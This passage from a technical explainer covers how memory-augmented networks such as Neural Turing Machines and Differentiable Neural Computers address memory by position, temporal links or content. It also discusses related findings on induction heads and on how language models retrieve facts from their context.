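The first term removes old links to and from any slot that the network is now writing to. The second adds a link to that slot from the one written before it. Links from a slot to itself are always 0.

Suppose the network writes to slot 5, then slot 2, then slot 7, each time with a perfectly sharp weighting. The first write creates no link because nothing came before it. The second sets L(2, 5) to 1, and the third sets L(7, 2) to 1. A read head can then turn its previous weighting w_prev into a forward weighting f or a backward weighting b:

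f = L w_prev and b = Lᵀ w_prev,

where Lᵀ is L with its rows and columns swapped. These take a head to quite different slots from the NTM's shift.

| Head is on | Next address | Forward link | Backward link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 5 | Slot 6 | Slot 2 | None |
| Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 7 | Slot 5 |
| Slot 7 | Slot 8 | None | Slot 2 |

If a head follows a link that doesn't exist, its weighting is all zeros and it reads nothing. The forward link leads to the next address only if the network filled its slots in numerical order.

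In principle, idle steps between two writes don't affect the link between them. If the network writes to slot 5, waits fifty steps and then writes to slot 2, the link is the same as if it had written to slot 2 on the very next step. However, Pérez-Ortiz (2017) notes in *A bit-by-bit guide to the equations governing differentiable neural computers* that the write weighting is hardly ever exactly zero. If each idle step writes to other slots with a total weight of just 0.01, p keeps only 0.61 of its weight on slot 5 after fifty steps, and the link to slot 2 is weaker as a result.

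The matrix loses part of the write history when the network rewrites a slot. If the network now writes to slot 2 again, it deletes the links from 5 to 2 and from 2 to 7, and adds one from 7 to 2. It doesn't link 5 to 7, so a head on slot 5 has no link to follow, even though slot 7 still holds data written later in the same sequence. Recovering the full order of writes requires the recorded write weightings.

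The link matrix also grows quickly, since doubling the number of slots quadruples its size. Most of its entries are close to 0, so Graves and colleagues tested a version that keeps at most K links in each row and column. On a task of copying sequences of up to 100 vectors, K = 5 did as well as the full matrix, and they suggest that K = 8 is enough for a memory of any size.

### Choosing between links and content

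At each step, the controller gives every read head a read mode, which is a set of three non-negative weights that add up to 1. The head's final weighting is

w = π₁ b + π₂ c + π₃ f,

where b and f are the backward and forward weightings and c is the result of a content lookup. If π₃ is close to 1, for example, the head moves through the slots in the order of writing and ignores its key. None of the three modes keeps a head where it is, so to read the same slot twice in a row it normally has to find it again by content.

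The read mode is useful for inspection because it shows how the head chose a slot, which the weighting alone does not. When a DNC was following a route on the Underground map, one read head used forward links to fetch the stored instructions in order, while the other used content lookup to find the stations. A plot of the read modes shows this difference directly. The read mode is less informative when two modes lead to the same slot, since either could have selected it alone.

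### Why following links blurs the weighting

When a write is spread over several slots, the links it creates are spread too. Suppose the network again writes to slots 5, 2 and 7, but each write puts 0.9 of its weight on its target and 0.1 on slot 9. The link from 5 to 2 is now 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and there are weak links to and from slot 9. A head that starts entirely on slot 5 has 0.81 of its weight on slot 2 after one step forward, and 0.66 on slot 7 after two. By then its total weight has dropped to 0.74, so the vector it reads is smaller and also mixes in content from other slots. In a longer sequence with links of this strength, the weight on the correct slot would be about 0.12 after ten steps.

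Later writes degrade old links. If a write to some other slot leaks 0.1 of its weight onto slot 2, the update multiplies the link from slot 5 to slot 2 by 0.9, reducing it from 0.81 to 0.73. It also creates a false link to slot 2 from the last slot written. The links in a long-lived sequence deteriorate even when no head uses them, and the errors compound with each step a head takes along the sequence.

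Csordás and Schmidhuber proposed sharpening the forward and backward weightings before mixing them with the content lookup. For a weighting d, they compute

S(d, s)(i) = d(i)^s / Σ d(j)^s,

where the controller emits a separate exponent s for each direction. This has the same form as the NTM's sharpening. In the example, the first step forward from slot 5 gives 0.81 to slot 2 and about 0.08 to slot 9. With s = 2, sharpening raises the weight on slot 2 to 0.99, and the next step starts from there. The links themselves stay as they were, so if a false link has become stronger than the true one, sharpening makes the error worse.

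With sharpening, the forward weighting stayed sharp until the end of each repetition on the repeated copying task. Without it, the weighting was blurry and the trained network hardly used its links. But sharpening hurt performance on associative recall and did not help on bAbI. Csordás and Schmidhuber suspect that bAbI stories rarely require reading word by word, because many words and even whole sentences between two clues are irrelevant. They recommend testing whether sharpening helps on each task.

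Their formula also adds a small constant to every element of d to avoid dividing by zero, which changes what happens at the end of a sequence. If a head follows a forward link from the last slot written, d is zero everywhere, and the constant turns it into an equal weight on every slot, whereas the original DNC would have read nothing. In a trace of the modified network, a uniform forward weighting may therefore mean that the sequence has ended.

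### Learned, numbered and continuous addresses

Other designs give slots explicit addresses, which a head can look up or move between. *Dynamic Neural Turing Machine with Continuous and Discrete Addressing Schemes* (Gulcehre, Chandar and colleagues, 2016) divides each slot into an address vector and a content vector. The network learns the address vectors during training and then keeps them fixed, while it continues to read and write the content vectors. The controller compares its key with both parts, so it can favour a slot for its location, its content or a mixture of the two. At the start of each story the contents are all zero, so the slots differ only in their addresses. Unlike an NTM's shift, this addressing scheme lets the network learn to jump between slots that are not neighbours.

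On bAbI, with three lookups at each step, the Dynamic NTM had an average error of 24.2%, compared with 32.9% for an NTM that used both content and shifts. The Dynamic NTM also favours slots it hasn't used recently, so the address vectors may not account for the whole gain. Reading a slot returns its address vector along with its contents, and in early experiments some networks used the addresses simply as extra learned weights. This matters for inspection because such a network reads from memory without retrieving anything it stored there. Gulcehre and colleagues therefore added a training penalty that encourages heads to read slots the network has already written to.

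In *Enhancing Length Extrapolation in Sequential Models with Pointer-Augmented Neural Memory*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) number the slots in binary, as computers do. A separate recurrent network moves a pointer from one address to the next and doesn't receive the stored data as input. To copy a list, it only has to learn to add 1 to the current address. It would handle addresses that never appeared in training poorly, so each training sequence starts at a random address. A three-item list might occupy addresses 3 to 5 in one example and 700 to 702 in another. After training on sequences of up to about 10 items, the model copied sequences up to eight times as long with an average accuracy of 74.8%, compared with 60.2% for the best competitor at each length. Since the pointer's path doesn't depend on the data, two lists of the same length at the same addresses produce the same path.

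Yang and Rush replace numbered slots with positions in a continuous space, such as a plane. The head is a point in this space, and the controller can move it any distance in any direction. Each write stores a new vector at the write head's current position, and a read gives more weight to vectors stored closer to the read head. An earlier paper, *Lie Access Neural Turing Machine* (2016), compares jumping to a new position with random access in a computer, and "dragging" the old position with sequential access. Moving by (3, 1) and then by (−3, −1) returns the head exactly to where it started. Reads can still mix nearby vectors, but this blur doesn't carry over into the next move, because the head's position is a single point and not a weighting.

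Yang and Rush tested several versions on eight tasks, with inputs twice as long as those in training. For every task, at least one version got more than 90% of the sequences entirely right. A network that combined content lookup with soft shifts got fewer than 25% right on seven of the eight tasks, though it was much simpler than a full NTM. One task was to output the items in odd positions first, then those in even positions. The trained network wrote the items in a zigzag, with odd-position items on one side and even-position items on the other, and then read along two parallel lines.

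## When is position needed, and can content lookup stand in for it?

When Graves and colleagues introduced the NTM, they wrote that content-based addressing is strictly more general than location-based addressing, because a slot can store its own address next to its data and a lookup can then search for that address. They also reported that built-in shifts were essential for some forms of generalisation. These claims can both be true, because training may not find the weights that would let a network manage without shifts.

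### Variables need names

*Neural Turing Machines* (Graves et al., 2014) uses multiplication as its example. A procedure for f(x, y) = x × y should work for any two numbers. Suppose slot 1 holds x = 3 and slot 2 holds y = 7. A key for 3 would find slot 1, but the controller needs the value of x to produce that key, and it gets that value only by reading the slot. If x and y are both 7, a key for 7 matches both slots equally well. With location-based addressing, the controller can read one slot, move to the other and multiply the two values, whatever they are.

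Strictly speaking, x needs a name that doesn't depend on its value, and a position is only one kind of name. Each slot could hold a tag meaning "x" or "y" beside the number, and the controller could search for the tag. Training only has to find two tags that differ, and the same two work for every multiplication. So content lookup can stand in for position here, as long as the number beside the tag doesn't disturb the match. (The mask that Csordás and Schmidhuber added to the DNC deals with that problem.)

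A long list is harder because the controller has to produce a tag for every item in order, so 120 items need 120 tags. If the training lists had at most 20 items, the controller has never produced a 21st tag. It will get that tag right only if it has learned a rule for turning each tag into the next and the rule still works beyond the 20th. A shift needs no such rule, because the controller emits the same "+1" after item 20 as after item 2, and the memory computes the next location.

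How hard the rule is to learn depends on the address code. The table compares three ways to number 128 slots. The last column gives the key strength β at which the correct slot gets ten times the second-highest weight, if the lookup compares only the address codes.

| Address code | Elements per slot | How to get the next address | β needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single 1 among zeros | 128 | Move the 1 along by one place | 2.3 |
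| Binary number, with digits of +1 and −1 | 7 | Add 1, carrying where necessary | 8.1 |
| Point on a circle | 2 | Rotate by 2.8 degrees | about 1,900 |

The circle has the simplest rule, since the same small rotation always gives the next address, but neighbouring addresses are so similar that an error of 1.4 degrees in the key is enough to put a head on the wrong slot. Binary addresses are much easier to tell apart, but carrying can change every digit at once. The first code is the easiest to match, but an ordinary network would have to learn each of the 128 moves separately unless the designer wired them in, which amounts to building in a shift.

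Le and colleagues faced the same problem with unseen addresses, which is why their pointer network trained on sequences that started at random ones.

### What happened when designers left out shifts or links

The DNC dropped the NTM's shifts. *Memory and attention in deep learning* (2021) describes the DNC as having no location-based attention, although its temporal links still choose slots by the order in which they were written. Other designers removed location-based reading entirely.

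Removing location-based shifts from an NTM made little difference to its average error on bAbI. Gulcehre and colleagues compared an ordinary NTM with one that could address memory only by content. With one lookup per step, the error was 31.4% with shifts and 33.6% without them. With three lookups, it was 32.9% and 32.8%. The error on some individual question types changed much more. With three lookups, removing the shifts reduced the error on type 9 from 37.8% to zero but raised it on type 13 from 5.8% to 83.1%. The researchers trained a separate model for each question type, so some of these changes may come from chance differences between training runs.

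In *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering*, Franke and colleagues removed the DNC's temporal links because their trained DNCs read only by content on bAbI and the link matrix was the main reason the model needed so much computer memory. This cut memory use by 30% to 70%. The models without links had low error rates on bAbI, so those questions don't require temporal links.

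Results differ on algorithmic tasks. In *Neural Attention Memory*, Nam and Seo (2023) built the NAM Turing Machine, whose heads can stay in place, step left or right, or jump to a slot whose stored key matches a query. They also trained a version that couldn't jump. The training examples had up to 10 digits, and the hardest test examples had 14 to 16. The table shows the percentage of test sequences that each model got entirely right.

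| Model | How heads find slots | Reversing digits | Removing zeros | Continuing a Fibonacci sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAM Turing Machine | Steps and content | 100% | 100% | 71.5% |
| Without jumps | Steps only | 100% | 100% | 1.1% |
| DNC | Content and temporal links | 100% | 60.1% | 0.0% |

Steps alone were enough for two of the tasks. On the Fibonacci task, the version without jumps scored only 40.4% at lengths it had trained on, compared with 97.4% for the full model. Jumps probably help here because each new number is the sum of the two before it, so a head has to move between matching digits of those two numbers. That distance grows as the numbers get longer, but a jump covers any distance in one move. The comparison with the DNC is less informative because the models differ in other ways, including how they write to memory.

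A head's position can be useful even when the memory holds almost nothing. In *Learning Operations on a Stack with Neural Turing Machines*, Deleu and Dureau (2016) trained an NTM to judge whether strings of parentheses were balanced. They kept the shifts, though they noted that recent models tended to drop them. The trained network barely wrote anything. It moved its read head one way for each opening parenthesis and back for each closing one, so the head's distance from its starting slot gave the number of parentheses still open.

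The NTM trained on strings of up to about 12 parentheses and still separated balanced from unbalanced strings perfectly at 20 times that length. Beyond that, its accuracy fell slightly, probably because the head ran out of slots. An LSTM generalized to strings about twice the training length. The NTM's controller had no hidden state in which to keep the count. In this network, the trace of the read head shows most of the computation, and a decoder trained on the slots would recover very little.

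### A content lookup that probably counts

A DNC has no shifts, so to copy a sequence it must follow links or find each vector by content. Csordás and Schmidhuber plotted the read modes of two DNCs on the same input from their repeated copying task. Both networks wiped freed slots, but only one sharpened its links.

The network without sharpening had a blurred forward weighting and read almost entirely by content. Its read mode shifted slightly towards the forward links when it began to repeat a sequence, but returned to content as the links blurred. The network with sharp links used them for every repetition.

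The vectors were random, so the first network couldn't have predicted the next vector and used it as a key. Csordás and Schmidhuber suggest that it probably used a learned counter. It would store a different code beside each vector, then go through the same codes again to read the vectors back. Each slot had room for a code because it had 16 elements and each vector had only 8 bits. The network needed only eight codes, since no sequence had more than eight vectors. If they are right, the network learned to store addresses as the NTM's designers had described, but on a task where the controller never had to count further than it had in training.

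They didn't confirm the counter, but the possibility matters for interpreting a trace. A read mode fully on content shows that the head compared a key with the slots, but not what the key stood for. If the key stands for "third item", the head will go to the third item whatever its data, and the read is positional in function. An observer who relied on the label would think that the network had recognised the data. One way to check is to swap the data in two slots, leaving the rest of each slot unchanged, and see whether the head follows the data.

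A learned counter should also fail on sequences much longer than those in training, and DNCs with a recurrent controller often do. In *State-Space Constraints Improve the Generalization of the Differentiable Neural Computer*, Ofner and Kern (2021) trained DNCs on sequences of 5 to 15 numbers. On the copying task, median accuracy stayed above 95% only up to length 17 with an ordinary LSTM controller, up to length 41 with a controller that had no hidden state, and up to length 39 with an LSTM whose state they constrained to encourage it to return to earlier states.

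The unconstrained LSTM usually moved into a new region of its state space at every step, as a counter would, though Ofner and Kern didn't test whether it was counting. They suspected that on longer inputs the state drifted into regions where the controller hadn't been trained.

They also looked at whether the networks read by link or by content while producing the output. Networks that copied well mostly followed links, while those that copied badly tended to mix the two. On sorting, the better networks read mainly by content, which makes sense because the output order differs from the order in which the items were written. These are correlations, and the constraints may have improved accuracy and separated the read modes independently.

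### Induction heads

The same choice between position and content arises in transformers. Their memory is the context, held as the stored keys and values of earlier tokens, which the model can't rewrite the way a DNC rewrites its slots. Each layer runs several lookups in parallel, called attention heads.

Induction heads, which researchers at Anthropic described in 2021, combine content and position. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace", and "Ada" appears again later. An induction head helps the model predict "Lovelace" by finding what followed "Ada" the first time. An NTM would do this with a content lookup followed by a shift of +1.

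A transformer does it in two layers. In the earlier layer, a head at "Lovelace" attends to the token just before it and adds a code for "Ada" to the vector at "Lovelace". In the later layer, the induction head at the second "Ada" searches for a token whose predecessor was "Ada" and attends directly to "Lovelace". This second lookup matches only content, because the first head has already done the positional step. Someone who recorded only the induction head's attention would see a jump to "Lovelace" and no shift.

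### How language models retrieve facts from the context

If a text lists what several people love, a language model could find what Ann loves by looking for Ann or by remembering that she came second in the list. Earlier studies, mostly with very short lists, had concluded that models use the position. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this on lists of 20 in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They used pairs of texts like these:

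| Place in list | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They ran the model on the second text and saved its internal vector at the last token, from a layer just before the model retrieves the answer. They then ran the model on the first text and put the saved vector in place of the original one. The new answer reveals what information the vector carried:

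- "Jam" means that it carried a position, because Ann came second in the second text and jam is second in the first.
- "Ale" means that it carried the name Ann, which the model then looked up in the first text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this the lexical mechanism.
- "Pie" means that it carried a pointer to the answer itself, which they call the reflexive mechanism.
- "Tea" means that the swap had no effect.

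The model needs the pointer because a transformer can only look back at earlier tokens. For the question "Who loves tea?", it can't have stored "tea" at "Tim", because "tea" came later. It first has to find a pointer to Tim and then follow it. To check that the vector held a pointer and not the answer itself, the researchers took the vector from a second text, whose answer, "cod", was missing from the first, and inserted it while the model processed the first text. When the vector came from the same layer as before, the model didn't answer "cod", because the pointer had nothing to point to. When it came from the next layer, where the model had already retrieved the answer, the model did answer "cod".

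Position dominated only at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for about 20% of the answers, and many of the other answers were items close to the right position, as if the positional signal were only approximate. The lexical and reflexive signals were more precise and helped the model select one item. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) repeated the positional test on one of the same models and also found that position explained the model's behaviour well at the ends of the list but much less well in the middle.

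Gur-Arieh and colleagues then tried to predict the probabilities one model gave each possible answer after a swap. A formula combining all three mechanisms scored 0.95 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.5 scored by treating every item as equally likely, because it concentrates probability on a single item where the model spreads it over several. When the researchers put long filler text between the items, the model relied less on the name and slightly more on position, even though the positional signal became less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, apart from the first item.

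How a model stores positions bears on the NTM designers' first claim. Earlier work had found that models attach an "ordering ID" to each item, a code for its place in the list. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) explains that the model later matches this code as it would match a name, so the item carries its own address and the model finds it by content lookup. The codes seem to have the same weakness as the points on a circle, since neighbours in the middle of a long list are hard to tell apart.

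An attention weight alone can't show whether a read was positional, because the score behind it is a dot product, which adds up contributions from different parts of the query and key. A score of 6 might be 5 from position and 1 from content, or the reverse. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) isolates the two contributions in separate subspaces of the queries and keys, and intervenes on each.

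Some addresses have more than one part. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports a grid-like code in which each cell stands for an entity and a relation. Such a code could keep Ann's favourite drink separate from her home town, whereas a single list position could not.

### What shifts the balance in transformers

Training data can change which mechanism a model uses most. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) applies the same kind of swap to models that answer questions about up to eight objects. Models trained only on text relied on position. A model trained on both images and text mainly matched content, even when the test input was text. Adding noise to the text during training increased content matching, but the models still relied mainly on position.

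How much a model relies on position also varies with its architecture. Many language models use rotary positional encoding (RoPE) in every layer. It rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the match between them depends partly on how far apart the tokens are. Some newer models vary the encoding between layers or omit it from some layers. Enouen and Galhotra ran the swap test on 22 models and divided the number of positional answers by the number of lexical and reflexive ones. The ratio was at least 0.59 in every model with uniform RoPE and at most 0.53 in every model with a mixed design.

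These models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also compared three small models that differed only in their attention design. The first uses RoPE and full attention in every layer. In the second, half the layers attend only to the nearest 128 tokens. The third is like the second, but its full-attention layers have no positional encoding. The last three rows of the table give accuracy on retrieval tasks.

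| | RoPE throughout | RoPE, half the layers local | RoPE in local layers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of positional to other answers | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Decoder accuracy for place in list | 94.8% | 91.6% | 82.7% |
| Decoder accuracy for the item's name | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| Finding all the values stored under one key | 35.0% | 44.0% | 80.8% |
| Picking one of four keys with no words in common | 97.0% | 92.6% | 88.2% |
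| Picking one of four keys that share two of their four words | 84.6% | 75.4% | 57.4% |

Removing the encoding from half of the layers made the model less positional, but limiting the other half to nearby tokens did not. The removal also made an item's place in the list harder to decode, while the name remained as easy to decode. The third model was much better at collecting everything that matched a key, but worse at choosing between similar keys. Enouen and Galhotra attribute both effects to the greater use of content. This is plausible, since similar keys are what a content lookup confuses, but they did not test it directly by changing the mechanism within a single model.

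## What have researchers learned by watching small models use their memory?

When Graves and colleagues introduced the NTM in 2014, they wrote that a feedforward controller's reads and writes are usually easier to interpret than the internal state of a recurrent network. Unlike an LSTM, a feedforward controller has no hidden state, so it has to store anything it will use later in the external memory.

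Castellini (2019), in *Learning Numeracy*, trained NTMs with feedforward and LSTM controllers to add binary numbers of up to 8 bits, then plotted one 8-bit sum for each. The feedforward version stored the first number in consecutive slots. As each bit of the second number arrived, it read the matching bit of the first and wrote a result further along. Castellini had expected the network to wait for both numbers before adding, but could still follow what it did. The LSTM version first stored something, presumably the first number, then gradually stopped writing. Castellini thought it had probably switched to using its hidden state.

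The feedforward version also made fewer errors on numbers of up to 48 bits. But even its trace was hard to read on multiplication, and Castellini wrote only that it "could mean" the controller was mixing the two numbers as they came in. A controller without a hidden state has to pass information through the memory, but its procedure may still be hard to work out.

### Five tasks from 2014

Graves and colleagues trained NTMs on five small tasks and inferred a procedure for each from plots of the reads and writes.

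| Task | Training inputs | Longer inputs | Inferred procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 to 20 vectors | A few errors at 120 vectors | Write to consecutive slots, return to the start, read in order |
| Repeat copy | 1 to 10 vectors, 1 to 10 repeats | Almost perfect at twice the length, but loses count of the repeats | As for copy, returning to the start for each repeat |
| Associative recall | 2 to 6 items | Nearly perfect at 12 items with a feedforward controller | Look up a summary of the query item, then move one slot forward |
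| Predicting the next bit | 200 bits | None reported | Keep a tally for each recent pattern of bits |
| Priority sort | 20 vectors | None reported | Calculate each vector's slot from its priority, then read in order |

For the copy task, they summarised the procedure as a short program:

1. Move the head to a start slot.
2. Write each input vector to the current slot and move forward one slot, until the end marker arrives.
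3. Return to the start slot.
4. Read the current slot, output its contents, move forward one slot and repeat.

The trace fits this program closely. The weightings were sharp, the network read the same slots it had written to, and the vectors it read matched the ones it had added. The program also explains why sequence length was limited. The memory was a ring of 128 slots, so on a longer sequence the write head returned to the first slots and overwrote them.

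The printed trace shows only the final weightings, but Graves and colleagues concluded that the head used shifts to move along the sequence and content lookup to jump back to the start. If shifts can only reach neighbouring slots, only a lookup can make that jump in one step. A read head that stayed on one slot for a step too long would produce the duplicated vector in the 120-vector test, but they didn't trace the error to a particular read.

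On repeat copy, the network wrote the sequence once and read through it six times. It also visited a separate slot that seemed to send the head back to the start, like a "goto" statement. But the trace doesn't show how the network counted the repeats, which is the part that failed. When the researchers asked for more repeats than in training, the network kept copying fairly accurately but emitted the end marker after every repeat beyond the eleventh. They suspected the problem was the input format, which gave the number of repeats as a single scaled number.

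This failure may not be typical. Aleš (2016), in *Neural Turing Machines: Convergence of Copy Tasks*, reported highly accurate predictions with twice as many repeats and sequences twice as long as in training.

### A read that looked like a direct jump

In the associative recall task, the network sees a list of items, each made of three vectors, and then receives one of them as a query. It must output the item that followed the query in the list. Graves and colleagues plotted a single episode from an NTM with an LSTM controller and one head. The query was item 2, and the network correctly produced item 3.

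From the read weightings alone, the head seemed to jump straight to item 3, even though nothing in the query resembles item 3. The writes showed how it got there. The network wrote a different vector to memory at each delimiter between items, and the lookup key after the query corresponded to the vector written just after item 2. The researchers concluded that the network compresses each item into a one-slot summary, recomputes the summary when it sees the query, looks it up and then shifts forward by one slot.

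For example, suppose item 2 occupies slots 5 to 7 and item 3 occupies slots 9 to 11. The network writes the summary of item 2 to slot 8. Given the query, the network produces a key that matches slot 8, and a shift of +1 moves the head to slot 9, the start of item 3. Slot 8 never shows up as a read, because the match and the shift happen within a single step.

This interpretation required the added vectors and the lookup key as well as the weightings. It also shows that a trace can be informative even with a recurrent controller. The LSTM must still have done part of the computation, because a single summary has to combine three vectors that arrived at different steps.

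### Tracing a mistake to the wrong slot

Two of the 2014 traces did more than illustrate a procedure. In one of them, the task was to predict the next bit in a sequence. For each sequence, Graves and colleagues drew up a random table with the probability of a 1 after each of the 32 possible runs of five bits. They used the table to generate 200 bits, which the network had to predict one at a time. If a run of five bits has so far led to N₁ ones and N₀ zeros, the best estimate of the probability that the next bit is 1 is

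(N₁ + ½) / (N₁ + N₀ + 1).

The NTM came close to this optimum without reaching it, and did slightly better than an LSTM.

In the trace, whenever the same five bits recurred, the read head returned to the same slot, and the write head wrote to it one step later. This is consistent with the network keeping a tally in each slot, reading it to predict the next bit, and updating it once that bit was known. The vectors added after a 1 and after a 0 were clearly anti-correlated, as they would be if they changed the tally in opposite directions.

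The write weightings also grew fainter each time the same five bits recurred. Graves and colleagues suggest that the slot may store a ratio of ones to zeros instead of separate counts. The formula makes this plausible, because a stored ratio needs smaller and smaller corrections as observations accumulate. The first 1 after a given five-bit run raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.75, but if three ones and a zero have already followed that run, another 1 raises it only from 0.7 to 0.75.

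The network made two clear mistakes in the sequence they plotted, and they used the trace to explain one. The last five bits had been 01101, but the head appears to have read the slot for 01111, which differs by one bit. The trace therefore suggests a specific fault in the lookup, which the prediction alone would not have revealed. This is only one event, though, and an intervention would have been more convincing. If moving the read to the slot for 01101 had improved the prediction, that would have shown that the misread caused the mistake.

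### Sorting by calculating a slot

In the priority sort task, the network received 20 vectors, each with a random priority between −1 and 1, and had to output the 16 with the highest priorities, in order. Graves and colleagues chose 16 to see whether the network would use a heap sort, a standard method that arranges items in a binary tree.

The trace pointed to something simpler. The network seemed to use each vector's priority to decide where to write it, then read through the memory in order. To test this, the researchers fitted a linear function of priority to the observed write positions:

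slot = a + b × priority

For example, with a = 50 and b = 40, a vector with priority −1 would go to slot 10 and one with priority 0.5 to slot 70. Reading the slots in order would then return the vectors sorted, so the network would never have to compare two of them.

The fitted positions closely matched the observed ones. This is better evidence than a description of the plot, because the hypothesis could have failed. If the network had stored the vectors in the order they arrived, their positions would have been unrelated to their random priorities, and no straight line would have fitted them.

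The comparison has limits, though. Graves and colleagues showed the match as a plot and reported no measure of error. A straight line would also place two vectors with almost equal priorities in the same slot or neighbouring ones, and it doesn't explain how the network separates them. With a feedforward controller, the best performance required eight parallel read and write heads, so the full procedure may be much more complicated than the line suggests.

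### Following a route on the London Underground

In 2016, Graves and colleagues trained DNCs on randomly generated graphs and tested them on a map of the London Underground without retraining. In the traversal task, the network received the connections on the map in random order, followed by a starting station and a list of lines to take. It had to return every connection along the route.

The published trace covers a region with 7 stations and 18 connections. One read head followed temporal links through the stored instructions while the other looked up connections by content. The table shows how the two heads together produced this route.

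| Instruction reached by following links | Connection to find by content |
|---|---|
| Victoria line, northbound | Victoria to Green Park |
| Victoria line, northbound | Green Park to Oxford Circus |
| Central line, eastbound | Oxford Circus to Tottenham Court Road |
| Northern line, southbound | Tottenham Court Road to Leicester Square |
| Piccadilly line, westbound | Leicester Square to Piccadilly Circus |
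| Bakerloo line, northbound | Piccadilly Circus to Oxford Circus |
| Central line, eastbound | Oxford Circus to Tottenham Court Road |

Only the first instruction names a station, so each later lookup needs the destination found by the previous lookup. Temporal links suit the instructions because the model has to read them in a fixed order. The connections arrived in random order, so content lookup is a good way to find them.

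On the full map of 84 connections, DNCs got 98.8% of seven-step traversals right. The best LSTM the researchers could find averaged 37% accuracy on the first and easiest lesson of the training programme.

They also tested whether the network stores each connection in its own slot, as the trace suggested. If it does, a graph with more connections should need correspondingly more slots. They took a DNC trained with 256 slots, varied the number of slots and the number of connections, and found that the memory it needed did rise with the number of connections. This result covers many graphs, so it supports the one-slot-per-connection reading much better than the single episode does.

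The trace is less helpful for the shortest-path task, in which the network has to find a shortest route between two stations. DNCs managed this for only 55.3% of the four-step routes on the map, even though the researchers restricted each move to connections that leave the current station. The researchers suggested, based on a visualisation of the memory, that the network explored outwards from both stations until the two searches met. This doesn't explain why the network failed on the other routes. Comparing the failed searches with the successful ones might show what went wrong.

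The network may have run out of time. It had ten steps without input to plan its route, and a search that spreads one connection at a time could need more. *DNCs Require More Planning Steps* (2024) argues that DNCs need longer planning phases.

### Averaging over 500 inputs

Most of the traces described so far come from single episodes. In *Understanding Memory Modules on Learning Simple Algorithms*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2019) objected that earlier work had guessed a model's strategy from one visualisation without checking the guess. They trained an NTM with an LSTM controller and 20 memory slots to reverse sequences of up to 5 vectors, and it generalised to sequences of up to 10.

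To see its typical behaviour, they ran 500 random sequences of the same length and averaged the position of each head at each step. They calculated the position as

p = Σ w(i) i,

the sum over all slots of the slot number multiplied by its weight. They then wrote down the apparent strategy as pseudocode. The network writes the first vector to slot 17 and moves forward one slot at a time, going from slot 19 round to slot 0. At the end marker, the read head goes to the last slot written, and then it moves back one slot at a time. For five vectors, the network writes to slots 17, 18, 19, 0 and 1 and reads slots 1, 0, 19, 18 and 17.

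Averaging makes it less likely that the pattern is a quirk of one input, but it can hide how a head spreads its weight. A head with half its weight on slot 3 and half on slot 7 has an average position of 5, the same as a head entirely on slot 5. The average can be badly misleading where the ends of the ring meet, since equal weights on the neighbouring slots 19 and 0 give 9.5. Readers therefore need to look at the individual weightings as well as the average.

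Wang and colleagues then checked the pseudocode against what the slots contained. If it is right, slot 18 should hold the second input vector once the network has written it. They restricted the inputs to nine different vectors, so that each could have a label from 1 to 9. The check had four steps:

1. Collect the contents of one slot at the same time step in many runs.
2. Label each of these stored vectors with the input that the pseudocode puts there.
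3. Use t-SNE, a method that draws similar vectors close together on a flat plot, to display them.
4. Look for clusters that each have a single label.

Correct labels gave compact clusters. When the researchers deliberately took labels from the wrong position in the sequence, the labels were jumbled. The inputs were random, so those labels had no reason to match the clusters.

The check can confirm that a slot carried information about a particular input at a particular time, but not that the network used this information to produce its output or that the slot held nothing else. A jumbled plot doesn't prove that the information was missing, since the network might store it in a form that has little effect on the overall similarity between vectors.

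It also can't confirm how the heads moved. The pseudocode moves the read head back one slot at a time, but a network that found each slot by content could read the same slots in the same order, with the same contents and clusters. Rearranging the slots and seeing where the head went would distinguish the two methods.

The researchers' second task was to evaluate arithmetic expressions without brackets, such as 8 + 6 × 3 − 4, keeping only the last digit of each intermediate result. A network with a stack generalised to longer expressions but the NTM didn't, so they analysed only the stack network. They inferred a strategy in which the network emptied the stack at every plus or minus sign but kept five variables in the controller. Even if they inferred this correctly, a record of the stack alone would leave out much of the calculation.

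### Some memories are easier to read than others

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) made a much larger comparison, with 15 tasks and 20,910 trained models. They trained the networks on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 41 to 500. One type of network had a stack, and another had a tape with a head that could write, step or jump.

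The stack networks mostly used standard textbook methods. To reverse a string, they pushed each symbol onto the stack and then popped them all off. To evaluate expressions with brackets, they pushed the last result when a bracket opened and popped it when the bracket closed. On a task that only required checking whether a count was odd or even, they never pushed anything, so a trace can also show that a network isn't using its memory.

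Delétang and colleagues found the tape networks less interpretable, but they could follow one that learned to output a string twice. Given the input "aaba", the network wrote the string to the tape, duplicated it there by mixing two actions in one step, returned to the start and waited to begin its output.

The tape networks scored at least 90% on 11 of the 15 tasks, and the stack networks did so on 7. The more capable memory was therefore harder to interpret. This may be because an NTM can combine content lookup, shifts and blurred weightings, which leaves many more possible explanations of its behavior than a stack, which has only a few sensible patterns of use.

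### Would another network do the same?

A trace describes only one trained network. Training the same design again from different random starting weights (a different "seed") can produce a different result or fail. *Structured Memory for Neural Turing Machines* (2015) reported that the original NTM rarely converged on associative recall.

In *Implementing Neural Turing Machines*, Collier and Beel (2018) attempted a careful replication of the Neural Turing Machine (NTM), since its designers had released no code. They found seven public implementations, several of which were unstable during training or failed to reproduce the published results. Training depended heavily on what the memory contained before the first write. When every element started at 0.000001, the NTM learned to copy about 3.5 times faster than when it also had to learn the starting values. With random starting values, which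 five of the seven implementations used, it didn't learn to copy in the time allowed.

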